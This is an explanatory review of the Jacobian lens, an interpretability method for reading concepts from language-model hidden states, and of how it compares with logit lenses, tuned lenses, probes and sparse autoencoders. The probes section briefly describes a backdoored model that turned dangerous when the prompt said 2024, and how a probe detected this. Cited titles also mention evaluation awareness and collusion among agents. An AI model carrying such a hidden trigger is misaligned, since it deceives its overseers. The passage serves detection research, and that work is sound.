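The product W_U J_ℓ has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues call these rows J-lens vectors. Each is a direction in the hidden states at layer ℓ, and moving a state along it makes the model more likely, on average, to output its token now or later.

A token's direction usually changes from layer to layer. Suppose that the score for "spider" is again coordinate 1 of the final state, and that the later layers, on average, add twice coordinate 2 to coordinate 1. The J-lens vector for "spider" at the earlier layer is then (1, 2). The state (1, 3) therefore scores 1 + 6 = 7 for "spider". This is also what coordinate 1 of the translated state would be. (In a real model, the vector should also include the learned factors from the last rescaling.)

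Scoring a single token this way is useful when someone already knows what to look for and wants, for example, to flag every position where "fake" scores above some threshold. It doesn't require the full matrix. *JLence* explains that a backward pass starting from one token's row of W_U gives that token's vector directly, so a text needs one pass instead of thousands.

The same calculation works on any direction in the residual stream. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses it to describe a direction in words, by listing the tokens whose J-lens vectors have the highest and lowest products with that direction.

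The highest-scoring words tend to be repetitive, because related words have similar vectors. Suppose the J-lens vectors at some layer are (1, 0) for "spider", (0.96, −0.28) for "spiders" and (0, 1) for "legs", and the state is (4, 1). The scores are 4, 3.56 and 1, so the top two words are "spider" and "spiders". But the state is four times the "spider" vector plus the "legs" vector. "Spiders" scores highly only because its vector is close to that of "spider".

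To get a less repetitive list, Gurnee and colleagues look for a few J-lens vectors whose weighted sum is close to the state, with no negative weights. They use an algorithm called gradient pursuit, which builds the sum one vector at a time. At each step, it picks the vector that best matches the part of the state still unexplained, adjusts the weights of all the vectors picked so far to improve the fit, and subtracts the new sum from the state. In the example, it first picks "spider" with weight 4, which leaves a remainder of (0, 1). "Spiders" scores −0.28 against this remainder and "legs" scores 1, so it picks "legs" next. The algorithm doesn't try every combination, so with thousands of overlapping vectors it may miss a better one.

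### The J-space

The J-space is the set of hidden states that one can write as a sum of a few J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights. The limit to a few vectors is essential because there are more tokens than dimensions, so one could build practically every state from enough vectors with any weights. The directions of different tokens also overlap, as *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) notes, so without the limit the same state would have many decompositions.

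Gurnee and colleagues usually allow at most 25 vectors because they found that about 25 are active at once in the middle layers. The limit is partly arbitrary, and they use lower limits in some experiments.

If at most k J-lens vectors can be combined at a time, the J-space is a union of cones, one for each choice of k vectors from the vocabulary. Despite its name, it isn't a space in the sense of linear algebra, because a subspace, such as a plane through the origin, contains the sum of any two of its members and the negative of each member. For example, if three J-lens vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and only one is allowed at a time, the J-space consists of three rays that start at the origin. Adding a point on one ray to a point on another gives a point between them, which isn't in the J-space. The negative of a point on a ray isn't in it either. In a space with more dimensions,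 allowing two vectors at a time would add the flat wedge between each pair of rays.

The J-space component of a hidden state is the nearest point to it in any of the cones, and the remainder is the non-J-space component. If the J-space were a plane, one could find this point by dropping a perpendicular, but for the cones, gradient pursuit finds it approximately. The J-space component accounts for at most about 10% of the variance of the hidden states. Two similar states can have their nearest points in different cones, so a small change to a state can change the list of words.

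It isn't obvious how to tell whether two J-spaces are similar, such as those from different variants of the Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues propose measuring how far the model's actual hidden states lie from each J-space and averaging the differences between the two distances. By this measure, two J-spaces can be close even if they share no vectors. The measure is suitable for comparing how well J-spaces approximate the hidden states, but two that are close could still produce different words for the same state.

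### Where the workspace layers are

The lens produces a readout at every layer, but in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5 the words are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they are mostly predictions of the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the layers in between, from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, the workspace. The name comes from global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account in which the brain shares a small amount of information among many specialised processes.

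To find the boundaries, they computed several statistics at 25 evenly spaced layers:

- *Similarity between layers.* For each layer, they measured how similar the J-lens vectors of different tokens are to one another, then compared the resulting patterns between layers.
- *Next-token accuracy.* They checked how often the top of the readout included the token that the model considered most likely to come next.
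- *Excess kurtosis.* This statistic is near zero when scores follow a bell curve and high when a few tokens stand far above the rest.
- *Persistence.* They measured how often the same word stayed at the top of the readout at nearby positions, compared with the rate after shuffling the positions.
- *Dimensionality.* They calculated what share of the residual stream's dimensions they needed to capture most of the variation among the J-lens vectors.

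| | first third | middle layers | last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| similarity between layers | one block of similar layers | a long second block | a small third block |
| next-token accuracy | near zero | rises slowly | jumps |
| excess kurtosis | near zero | high | falls |
| persistence | near chance | high | falls towards chance |
| dimensionality | low | high | higher still |

The persistence results are probably the best reason to treat the middle layers as different in kind from the last ones. A readout that only predicts the next token should change at almost every position, whereas a topic or plan can stay relevant over many words. The lens's high accuracy in the last few layers is less informative, because it has few or no layers left to approximate, so it must agree closely with the model's output.

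All five statistics come from the lens itself. Noise in the first third of the layers could mean that they contain nothing the model could put into words, or that they do contain such information but the averaged Jacobian can't detect it. The second possibility is serious because these layers are furthest from the output, so a single matrix has to approximate the most computation.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test that doesn't use the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the blank with a blend of the vectors the model starts from when it processes two country names. They varied the blend from entirely one country to entirely the other, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured where the hidden state lay on the line between the states for the two unmixed countries.

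In the early layers, the state's position followed the proportions fairly smoothly, so a blend with 60% of one country lay roughly 60% of the way towards it. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, the state lay close to one country or the other, and a small change in the proportions around some threshold switched it between them. From the same depth, at least one of the two names also ranked highly in the lens's readout, even for the most ambiguous blends.

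This is good evidence that something in the model changes at about the depth where the readouts become meaningful. It doesn't show that the earlier layers contain nothing the model could put into words, and it doesn't support the boundary at 92%. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they chose that boundary somewhat after the fact and have no principled definition that separates a workspace representation from a next-token prediction. Next-token predictions also sometimes appear in the middle layers.

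Other models show a similar pattern, though the transitions can be more gradual. *JLence* reports that next-token accuracy in Qwen2.5 models is near zero in the early layers, rises slowly in the middle and jumps at the end. In the 42-layer Gemma-2-9b, accuracy stayed between 11% and 14% from layer 19 to layer 26. These layers are well inside the range from 38% to 92% of the model's depth.

Some later studies reuse the range without locating it again. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies the percentages to a model with 63 fitted layers and averages its readouts over layers 24 to 58. Fixing the layers in advance prevents the researchers from picking the ones that give the best results. But it assumes that the range starts and ends at the same relative depths as in Sonnet 4.5. If it doesn't, the average includes layers where the readout is noise or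 a prediction of the next token.

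## Which concepts the averaged Jacobian finds and which it misses

An average of Jacobians from many texts may not resemble the Jacobian of any one of them. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) computed 768 Jacobians in each of four open models and found that the average stretched and shrank hidden states in a clearly different pattern from the individual matrices. Even so, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that a token's J-lens vector is exactly the direction in which a small step raises that token's score fastest on average, because the average of many slopes is the slope of the average score. This doesn't explain why the words in a readout so often make sense, or which concepts never appear there. Two mathematical accounts from 2026 offer possible explanations.

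### The lens as a forecast of later states

In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues at Alibaba treat the lens as a way to forecast, from a hidden state, the average of the final-layer states at the same position and all later ones. Least-squares regression, which fits a straight line through scattered points, gives the best linear forecast of that average. By Stein's lemma, if a function's inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the function's average slope equals the slope of the regression line. The averaged Jacobian is such an average slope, so if the hidden states were Gaussian, it would give the best linear forecast of what the model is about to express.

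The function y = x³ shows why the condition matters. If x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the slope of the regression line are both 3. If x is instead always close to either −1 or 1, the average slope is still about 3, but the regression line runs approximately through (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so its slope is about 1.

The hidden states of transformers are far from Gaussian, and Ostrow and colleagues object that a few activations can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues allow for this by separating two errors: the error from using the average slope instead of the best one, and the error that remains because even the best straight line can't follow a curve. They estimated both in Qwen3-8B and found that they shrink in layers closer to the output. On this account, the lens should miss concepts in early layers and concepts whose effect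 on the output is strongly nonlinear.

Yan and colleagues also measured the size of the Jacobian between every pair of positions before averaging. A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total. Some of these linked a position to itself or its neighbours, where the state mainly affects the next word or two. Others involved particular positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. Yan and colleagues think these positions carry a few important concepts, the "sparse concepts" of the title. But they measured only where the influence is large, which doesn't show what those positions represent.

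If most pairs contribute only noise, leaving them out should improve the lens. Yan and colleagues tested this on six kinds of prompt, each with a known intermediate concept. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which the concept was among the top ten words. They also counted how many consecutive layers, going back from the output, had the correct next token at the top.

| pairs of positions in the average | places showing the concept | layers showing the next token |
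|---|---|---|
| all | 18.7 | 0.94 |
| strongest 20% | 22.1 | 1.00 |
| strongest 1% | 16.5 | 0.98 |
| each position with itself only | 17.1 | 1.00 |
| all except each position with itself | 15.0 | 0.63 |

Keeping the strongest 20% raised the first count by 18%. The count rose most on multilingual prompts, from 40.1 to 48.4, but fell slightly on multi-step reasoning, the category closest to the spider prompt, from 16.6 to 16.4. The count can also rise because the same concept appears in more places, even if the lens finds no new concepts. Yan and colleagues tested only one model and describe the work as unfinished, so the adjustment is promising but unproven.

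### Effects that keep their direction

Ostrow and colleagues start from dynamical systems theory, where a Lyapunov exponent measures how fast a small disturbance grows or shrinks over time. A transformer has a finite number of layers, so they use the finite-time version, with layers in place of time steps. If a disturbance doubles at each of three layers, it ends up 8 times as large, and its exponent is log(8)/3, or about 0.69 per layer. A finite-time Lyapunov mode is a direction along which disturbances grow or shrink at a particular rate.

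Effects that point different ways cancel in the average, as the effects on "ant" did in the two-coordinate example. For any direction v of length 1, the size of its average effect is a product of three numbers:

size of J_ℓ v = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

Magnitude is the average size of the effect on later final states. Lag coherence is the share of that magnitude that survives averaging over the later positions of a text. Context coherence is the share of what survives that step that also survives averaging over different texts.

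Suppose adding a small amount of a concept moves the final state by (3, 4) at the next position and by (3, −4) at the position after that. Both effects have size 5, but their average, (3, 0), has size 3, so the lag coherence is 3/5 = 0.6. If this average is (3, 0) in half of all texts and (−3, 0) in the other half, the averages cancel and the context coherence is 0.

The topic of a document should have high lag coherence, because it stays relevant from word to word, while the type of the current word changes constantly. A concept has low context coherence if the surrounding text changes its effect, as in Ostrow and colleagues' example of a text that announces "today is opposite day".

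The product formula is true by definition for any averaged Jacobian, so Ostrow and colleagues instead tested whether one can predict from a task which features a trained model will represent coherently. They built an artificial task with three hidden variables that behave like hands on a clock with eight positions. At each step, a hand usually moves by its own fixed amount, but sometimes jumps to a random position. Some tokens reveal where all three hands are, and the rest are blank. To predict the next token, a model has to store the last revealed positions and compute where the hands have probably moved since.

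The ideal procedure for this is a Bayes filter, which keeps a probability for each possible position and updates it with every token. Ostrow and colleagues calculated the three factors exactly for the filter. Then they trained two-layer transformers on the same task and checked whether the lens ranked the hidden variables in the order the theory predicted. They varied one factor at a time:

- *Magnitude.* The hands avoided random jumps with probability 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95 per step. Information about a hand that rarely jumps stays useful for longer.
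- *Lag coherence.* One hand stood still, one moved two places per step and one moved four. A hand that moves four places out of eight lands on the opposite side every time, so its effects on successive predictions largely cancel.
- *Context coherence.* In a version with two-position variables, the previous token showed whether the next reading was reversed, so the same reading could mean opposite things.

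The Bayes filter matched the calculations. In the transformers, the lens ranked the variables correctly by magnitude in every training run. It ranked them correctly by lag coherence in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. It also ranked them correctly by context coherence, but the results were noisier, and the variable that should have scored 0 scored much higher. The theory also predicted how rarely a stationary hand must jump for the lens to rank it above a moving one. For the transformers, these predictions were off by up to 0.07 in the probability of not jumping.

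This is good evidence for the mechanism in tiny models on an easy task. Ostrow and colleagues didn't measure the coherence of a concept like "spider" in a language model, but they apply the theory to an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" ranked first in the readout at several layers, which fits the theory if the fruit stays relevant throughout the copying.

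The theory also suggests a way to look for what the lens misses. Ostrow and colleagues replaced the plain average over later positions with one whose weights rotate at a chosen rate. At the fastest rate, the weights alternate between plus and minus, so effects that reverse at every token add up instead of cancelling. In the clock task, these modified lenses favoured hands that moved at the matching speed. Similar lenses might reveal grammatical information in real models, but this is untested.

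### Where the accounts agree and differ

Both accounts imply that the lens will miss a concept whose effect depends heavily on the rest of the text. According to Yan and colleagues, such an effect is nonlinear, so no single matrix can reproduce it, while according to Ostrow and colleagues, it cancels out in the average. Only Ostrow and colleagues' account predicts that the lens will miss information that changes from word to word, even in late layers and when its effect is linear.

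Some evidence from Gurnee and colleagues fits that prediction. They checked whether directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned from the model's activations each pointed sharply at a few tokens in the lens. After they excluded directions that mainly predict the next token, at most about 15% did at any layer. The others were mostly for grammar and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. But such directions also have no obvious one-word name, and that alone could keep them out of the readout.

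Ostrow and colleagues analyse only effects on later positions, whereas the original definition of the lens also includes the effect on the same position. In the table above, a lens built from the same-position effect alone shows the intermediate concepts in 91% as many places as the full lens. So lag coherence probably explains only part of what the lens finds in practice, although context coherence matters for same-position effects too.

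### Concepts without a one-token name

The lens has one direction per token, so it can only name concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. For "photosynthesis", the lens can show at most the fragment "phot".

Adding or averaging the directions of the separate tokens doesn't solve this. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* points out that "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector. Taking the derivative of the probability of the whole phrase is also difficult, because the model gives a probability for "hole" only after it has produced "black".

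Gurnee and colleagues propose two extensions. The first, the template lens, covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes short passages that lead up to it and stop just before it. The researchers average the hidden states at the ends of these passages, subtract the average for all other words, and rescale the result so that directions that ordinarily vary a lot don't dominate. This takes a few hundred runs of the model per word.

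On 126 prompts with intermediate concepts one to four tokens long, the ordinary lens did well with one-token concepts but much worse with longer ones. The template lens roughly matched it on one-token concepts and did about equally well at every length. The researchers also used the template lens to intervene on a prompt asking for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. When they replaced "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" in the hidden states, the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". Replacing the J-lens vector for "tch" with the one for "beeth" didn't produce this change.

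In early layers, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate concept. A few words also appear in many readouts where they are irrelevant, and the researchers removed them from the list. At the last layer, the next word was among the lens's top ten only 67% of the time.

These problems help evaluate the forecasting account, because Gurnee and colleagues also use Stein's lemma to motivate the template lens. If the hidden states were Gaussian, the template lens should give nearly the same directions as the Jacobian lens for one-token words. The two lenses behave differently, which suggests that the non-Gaussian error matters in practice, though the difference could also come from using passages that all end right before the word.

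The second extension, the oracle lens, doesn't need a list of words. One trained model proposes phrases for a hidden state, and another converts each phrase into a template-style vector. Training rewards the first model when a weighted sum of these vectors comes close to the hidden state. In Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, the sums explained 31% of the variance on new text, after a rescaling that gives all directions equal variance. For some faulty code, the phrases included "delete keys while iterating", which correctly describes the bug.

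At most positions, the phrases look like predictions of the upcoming text. At full stops, line breaks and similar places, they often comment on the situation instead. Gurnee and colleagues think the oracle lens is less likely to invent content than methods that train both models together, because the second model stays fixed while the first learns. It also takes much more compute, since both models need training.

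### Missing relations and unreadable lists

Even with a complete vocabulary, the lens would still produce a list of separate words. A reader who sees "dog", "man" and "bite" can't tell who bit whom, and one who sees "fake" can't tell what is fake or whether the model is doing the faking. The model may well track these relations, since it often answers questions about them correctly, but the lens can't display them. The oracle lens does a little better because it can join words into a phrase, as in the description of the bug.

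Gurnee and colleagues say that most readouts in the middle layers are interpretable but some are not, and they haven't measured how many. The uninterpretable ones could be noise from the averaging, fragments of concepts that no single token names, or meaningful content that people fail to recognise. Without that measurement, the clear examples in publications are a poor guide to how interpretable the readouts from a new text will be.

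### The first third of the layers

The J-lens readouts in the first third of Sonnet 4.5 are nearly empty, and both mathematical accounts make it more plausible that this is a failure of the lens rather than a fact about the model. In Yan and colleagues' account, the linear approximation is least accurate in these layers because they are farthest from the output. In the coherence account, an early state passes through many layers that treat it differently in different texts, so more of its effects should cancel in the average. That would fit the finding that the J-lens vectors in these layers occupy only a few dimensions, which leaves the lens unable to detect anything outside them.

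The readout does show some concepts in the early layers. In the experiment with blended country names, an unmixed name appeared after only a few layers. But that name was the word at the position being read, so representing it took little computation.

A better lens that found abstract concepts in these layers would settle the question. One candidate is the R-Lens (Blank and colleagues, 2026), which changes the backward pass so that errors build up less. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the R-Lens reads earlier layers more cleanly, but it brought no improvement in the early layers on that study's own task, which concerned uncertainty in language models.

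The results are even worse in smaller models. The forum post *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* compares the Jacobian lens with the logit lens, which doesn't use a Jacobian. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. GPT-2 is old and small, so this is weak evidence about Sonnet 4.5, but it shows that averaging Jacobians doesn't reliably make early layers readable.

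### How much the J-space holds

Gurnee and colleagues give several figures for the capacity of the J-space, which seem to conflict because they measure different things. To count the active vectors at a single layer and position, they rebuilt the hidden state from J-lens vectors, adding one at a time until the next helped no more than a random direction would. The median count was about 25 in the middle layers and near zero in the first third of the layers.

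The 10% limit is on the share of the hidden states' variance that those vectors explain beyond what the same number of random directions would. This share looks small because variance depends on squared lengths. If the J-space component has length 3 and the remainder has length 9, the component accounts for 9 out of 90, or 10%, although it is a third as long as the remainder. A component with a small share can also still have a large influence. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction can dominate the averaged Jacobian while explaining almost none of the variance.

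To count concepts rather than vectors, Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted a word as present if it was among the top 25 in at least one of the middle layers. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read were present at a time, and this number didn't grow as the list went on. Only one or two were present at any single layer, so different layers seem to hold different words.

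When the list contained related words, by contrast, the readout included words the model hadn't read yet. After only "shark", it included "whale", "fish" and "ocean", and within a few words it included nearly all 80 members of the category. When the list switched to another category, the old words disappeared almost at once. The model was probably representing "sea animals" or "colours" as a whole, and the lens spread this single representation over the category's many tokens. This is why 25 active vectors can correspond to only one or two unrelated ideas.

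The averaged Jacobian was also less likely to find two concepts together when the model had to calculate one of them. Gurnee and colleagues had the model copy a sentence while concentrating on two topics, such as citrus fruits and farm animals. At tokens where one topic was in the top ten, the other was too 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if the topics didn't interfere. When they replaced one topic with the sum 3² − 2, the overlap fell to 9%, compared with an expected 29%. The answer to the sum still ranked in the top five somewhere in the response in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the model had only the sum to think about.

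## How the Jacobian lens compares with other readouts

Researchers could turn hidden states into readable output before the Jacobian lens, and some newer methods can describe concepts that no single token names. The methods differ mainly in what researchers train them to do, and these differences explain most of their typical errors.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Like the Jacobian lens, the logit lens takes a hidden state and returns a ranked list of tokens. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. It needs no fitting because it applies the model's last rescaling and unembedding matrix directly to the state, as if the remaining layers changed nothing. This works if a middle layer represents "spider" along the same direction as the last layer. That assumption is reasonable near the end of the model, where few updates remain, but less so in earlier layers.

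In the Gemma-3-4b example from *J-Space*, the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first by layer 22. The logit lens showed tentative continuations such as "been" and "not" in the lower layers, and showed "spider" only after layer 26. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the logit lens fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for the differences between layers. It also takes a hidden state and returns a ranked list of tokens, but it first applies a trained matrix A_ℓ and adds a trained constant vector b_ℓ:

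tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U (A_ℓ h + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring these probabilities as close as possible to the full model's next-token probabilities. So the tuned lens predicts the model's output from a middle layer, while the Jacobian lens averages how the output responds to small changes in that layer.

### Why the tuned lens skips to the answer

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on a prompt that Sonnet 4.5 answers with "red" after inferring that the question is about Mars. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed only fragments such as "vah" before about 58% of the model's depth, and showed "Mars" and "red" in later layers. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% onward, with "Mars" lower on its list in some layers.

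For example, suppose one coordinate of the hidden state stands for "spider" and is always either 0 or 2 in ordinary text. The later layers use its value as the score for "spider", and they add 4 to the score for "8" whenever it is above 1. The best linear prediction of the score for "8" is then twice the coordinate, which is exactly right at both 0 and 2. When the coordinate is 2, linear prediction gives "8" a score of 4 and "spider" a score of 2, so "8" ranks first.

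The averaged Jacobian gives a different result because a small change in the coordinate at 0 or 2 doesn't cross the threshold, so the derivative of the score for "8" is zero at both values. The Jacobian lens therefore gives 0 for "8" and 2 for "spider". It doesn't predict the model's output, "8", but it shows the concept from which the later layers compute that output. This insensitivity to the threshold is useful for reading intermediate concepts, but it makes attribution patching fail here, because that method has to estimate the effect of a large change.

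The two methods rank the words differently in this example because the coordinate takes only two values. If the coordinate were Gaussian, both methods would give the same ranking, by Stein's lemma. How much the lenses differ in a real model therefore depends partly on how far its hidden states are from Gaussian. They also differ because the tuned lens predicts only the next token.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, explains the difference in a similar way. A method that learns from correlations picks up whatever the model usually goes on to compute when a concept is present. The Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny increase in the concept, which is too small to set off that computation, so it mostly reflects what the state already contains.

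Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's matrix has almost no effect in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, and that the lens predicts better than the logit lens there because of the constant b_ℓ. When they removed the constant, the two lenses gave nearly identical readouts. The constant raises the same tokens whatever the state is, so the improvement at these depths contains no information about the text.

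### Tests on six sets of prompts

Gurnee and colleagues then tested the lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate concept in advance: two-step factual questions, associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming poetry and text with typos. Each concept had a one-token name that was not in the prompt and was not the predicted output. They applied each lens at one chosen position in each prompt and counted a concept as found at k if it was among the top k tokens at any layer. Pass@k is the share of concepts found. If the best ranks for four concepts are 1, 3, 20 and 500, pass@1 is 25%, pass@10 is 50% and pass@100 is 75%. To get a single score, they plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k and measured the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1.

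The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on two-step questions and associations, and substantially on the other four. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing on associations and poetry. At the positions chosen for those two sets, the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token had little chance of showing the concept. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online guide, reran the six sets with its own lens, and the Jacobian lens again beat the logit lens on all of them. On typing errors, the Jacobian lens scored 0.781 and the logit lens 0.432.

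These scores measure whether a known concept appears anywhere in the readouts. They don't measure how many of the other words are wrong, which matters more to someone who doesn't know the answer. Because a concept counts at any layer, they also reveal little about how early each lens finds it. The review interprets the results to mean that versions of the Jacobian lens that count only the effect on the same position are only slightly better than the logit lens, and that most of the Jacobian lens's lead comes from including effects on later words. But it adds that the intermediate concepts are probably still present in late layers, where the logit lens works well, so the test may miss an advantage these versions have in earlier layers.

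### Effects on the output

A lens can show the right word even when its direction for that word isn't the one the model uses. To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the hidden states and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed, using KL divergence. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the probabilities about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

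This result follows partly from the method, because the Jacobian lens chooses directions by their average effect on the output. A coordinate swap is a harder test because it succeeds only if the output changes to one particular new answer. In all three Claude models tested, swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions also succeeded substantially more often than swaps along those of the other lenses.

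The order reversed when the task was to predict the next token. The tuned lens was the most accurate at every depth, as expected from its training. The Jacobian lens was the least accurate, scoring below the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues see this as an advantage, and the other tests support this view. A lens that shows "spider" when the model is about to say "8" scores poorly on prediction because it has found the intermediate concept. But poor prediction alone isn't a good sign, since a lens that produced random words would also predict badly.

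### Where the lenses agree

The Jacobian lens has its clearest advantage over the logit lens in a limited range of layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how often the lenses had the same top word in Sonnet 4.5, and how similar their directions for the same token were:

| depth | Jacobian lens and logit lens |
|---|---|
| 0–33% | almost never agree, and neither gives meaningful words |
| 38–58% | directions become more similar, but top words still rarely match; the Jacobian lens begins to find intermediate concepts |
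| 62–92% | the logit lens begins to find them too, and the readouts converge |
| last few layers | both show the next token |

The two lenses differed most on two unusual prompts, a protein sequence and a face drawn with text characters. The logit lens gave mostly noise throughout, while the Jacobian lens showed a coherent series of concepts. On more ordinary prompts, Gurnee and colleagues say the logit lens captures much of the same content and is very useful in practice. *Silent Dissent*, a study of AI agents that yield to a majority, uses both lenses and leaves out the last layer because the two lenses are identical there.

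### Results on open models

The Jacobian lens's advantage on open models seems to depend on the model's size and on what researchers measure. *JLence* compared it with the logit lens on a prompt that asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the Jacobian lens ranked "France" first at layer 6 and "Paris" among the top five at layers 7 to 13. The logit lens didn't show "Paris" clearly until about layer 22. In Gemma-2-9b, "Paris" reached first place at layer 25 with the Jacobian lens and at layer 31 with the logit lens.

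"Paris" is the answer to this prompt, though, and "France" is the intermediate concept. The tuned lens also finds the answer early, so these ranks alone don't show that the Jacobian lens is better at reading intermediate concepts. In the smaller model, "France" appears just before "Paris", which is better evidence, but it comes from a single prompt.

*JLence* also checked how often each lens's top word matched the model's own prediction. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens did as well as the Jacobian lens or better. In Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens was ahead by layer 19, matching 10.7% of the time against 2.7% for the logit lens. At layers 19 to 26 of Gemma-2-9b, the Jacobian lens matched 11% to 14% of the time and the logit lens 6% to 8%. The Jacobian lens's lead in these two models is surprising because it came last at the same task in Sonnet 4.5.

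*J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* also reports poor results from tests of prediction. Its author, a self-described beginner, measured how well the lenses recovered the next token and the five tokens after the current one, but didn't test intermediate concepts. The Jacobian lens's failure on the next token is therefore consistent with the results from Sonnet. Its failure on later tokens is harder to explain, because the lens's derivatives include effects on later positions.

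The same post found that how the lens is computed can matter more in a small model. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text improved the lens's typical rank for the correct token in early layers from 8,320 to 408, though the logit lens still did better. In Sonnet 4.5, leaving out the first few tokens made no meaningful difference. In the small model, setting all but the largest 1% of the Jacobian lens's matrix entries to zero seemed to make it better than the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But its top tokens were then only commas, spaces and other common tokens, which score well on next-token tests whatever the text is about.

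*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that the core claims replicate on a much larger model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer agrees that the Jacobian lens is better than the logit lens, but finds this much less interesting than the evidence that models store intermediate concepts in a shared format. The reviewer expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives, and recommends it mainly for suggesting hypotheses.

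*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* examines whether different models arrange their J-lens vectors in the same way, using 1,456 words and 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 means the same arrangement and 0 means no relation, pairs of models from different families averaged 0.78 in late layers. The logit lens's directions, which are the rows of the unembedding matrix, averaged 0.64.

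They also tested steering between 17 of the language models. They fitted a rotation that maps one model's J-lens vectors onto another's, then used it to transfer vectors for words they had left out of the fit. The rotated vectors kept 92% of the steering effect that the best unrestricted linear map achieved. Errors in fitting each lens are unlikely to produce such similar patterns, so this is good evidence that J-lens vectors reflect something the models share. But the agreement between models doesn't show that the Jacobian lens is a better readout, because the hidden states themselves matched about as well, at 0.76, and reached 0.88 after the researchers limited extreme values.

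### Linear probes

Researchers train a linear probe on labelled examples to estimate the probability that a hidden state has one chosen property, such as being about a false statement. Kim and colleagues derive their concept activation vectors from classifiers of this kind. Unlike the lenses, a probe can test for a property that no single token names, but researchers have to think of the property first.

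A probe can be very good at detection. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on a model that behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and dangerously when it gave 2024. The researchers paired a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous with the answer "yes" and then with "no", and used the difference between the model's average hidden states in the two cases as a direction. Scores along that direction separated dangerous cases from normal ones almost perfectly, although none of the examples used to find it included the trigger or the dangerous behaviour.

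A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the property, and a flexible enough probe can learn patterns unrelated to it. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it reaches 90% accuracy on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, most of its success comes from the probe's flexibility. Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works, then intervening to test whether the model depends on what the probe found.

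*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) compared a probe with the Jacobian lens on Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English. When a question assumed a falsehood but asked about something else, the model went along with the falsehood for 18 of 25 facts. The researchers then examined 25 cases in which the model repeated a falsehood even though the correct answer ranked high in the lens's readouts. Removing the lens's direction for the false word restored the correct answer in 11 of them. Removing a random direction, or the direction for an unrelated word, restored it in none.

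Their probe, trained on 640 other prompts, reached 77% accuracy at layer 10, but removing the probe's direction restored no correct answers. They conclude that probes can detect information without finding what controls the output. That is true in general, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The lens direction represented the specific false word the model was repeating, while the probe's direction represented the difference between true and false statements, and it is unclear why removing that difference should restore a correct answer.

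The results on Minerva also give no clear reason to prefer the Jacobian lens to the logit lens. Davide and Collovà say the effective directions came from either the Jacobian lens or the plain unembedding matrix, at layers 19 to 29 of 32. In Sonnet 4.5, the two lenses' readouts converge at similar depths. The Minerva result does count against Barez and colleagues' claim that the logit lens is largely useless for interventions.

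### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes a hidden state and returns a short list of active features from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers train it, without labeled data, to rebuild the state from as few features as possible. It isn't limited to the model's vocabulary, so it can find grammatical features and concepts with no single-token name. But the features come without names, so a person or another model has to interpret each one, usually from the texts that activate it most.

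By mid-2024, researchers had applied the method to models with billions of parameters, but the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues lists several remaining problems. Some features never activate, and others are duplicates. One feature can take over part of another's role, so a feature for animals might not activate for spiders because a separate spider feature covers them. Retraining from a different random start can also produce different features, which makes it harder to treat any one dictionary as the model's own set of concepts.

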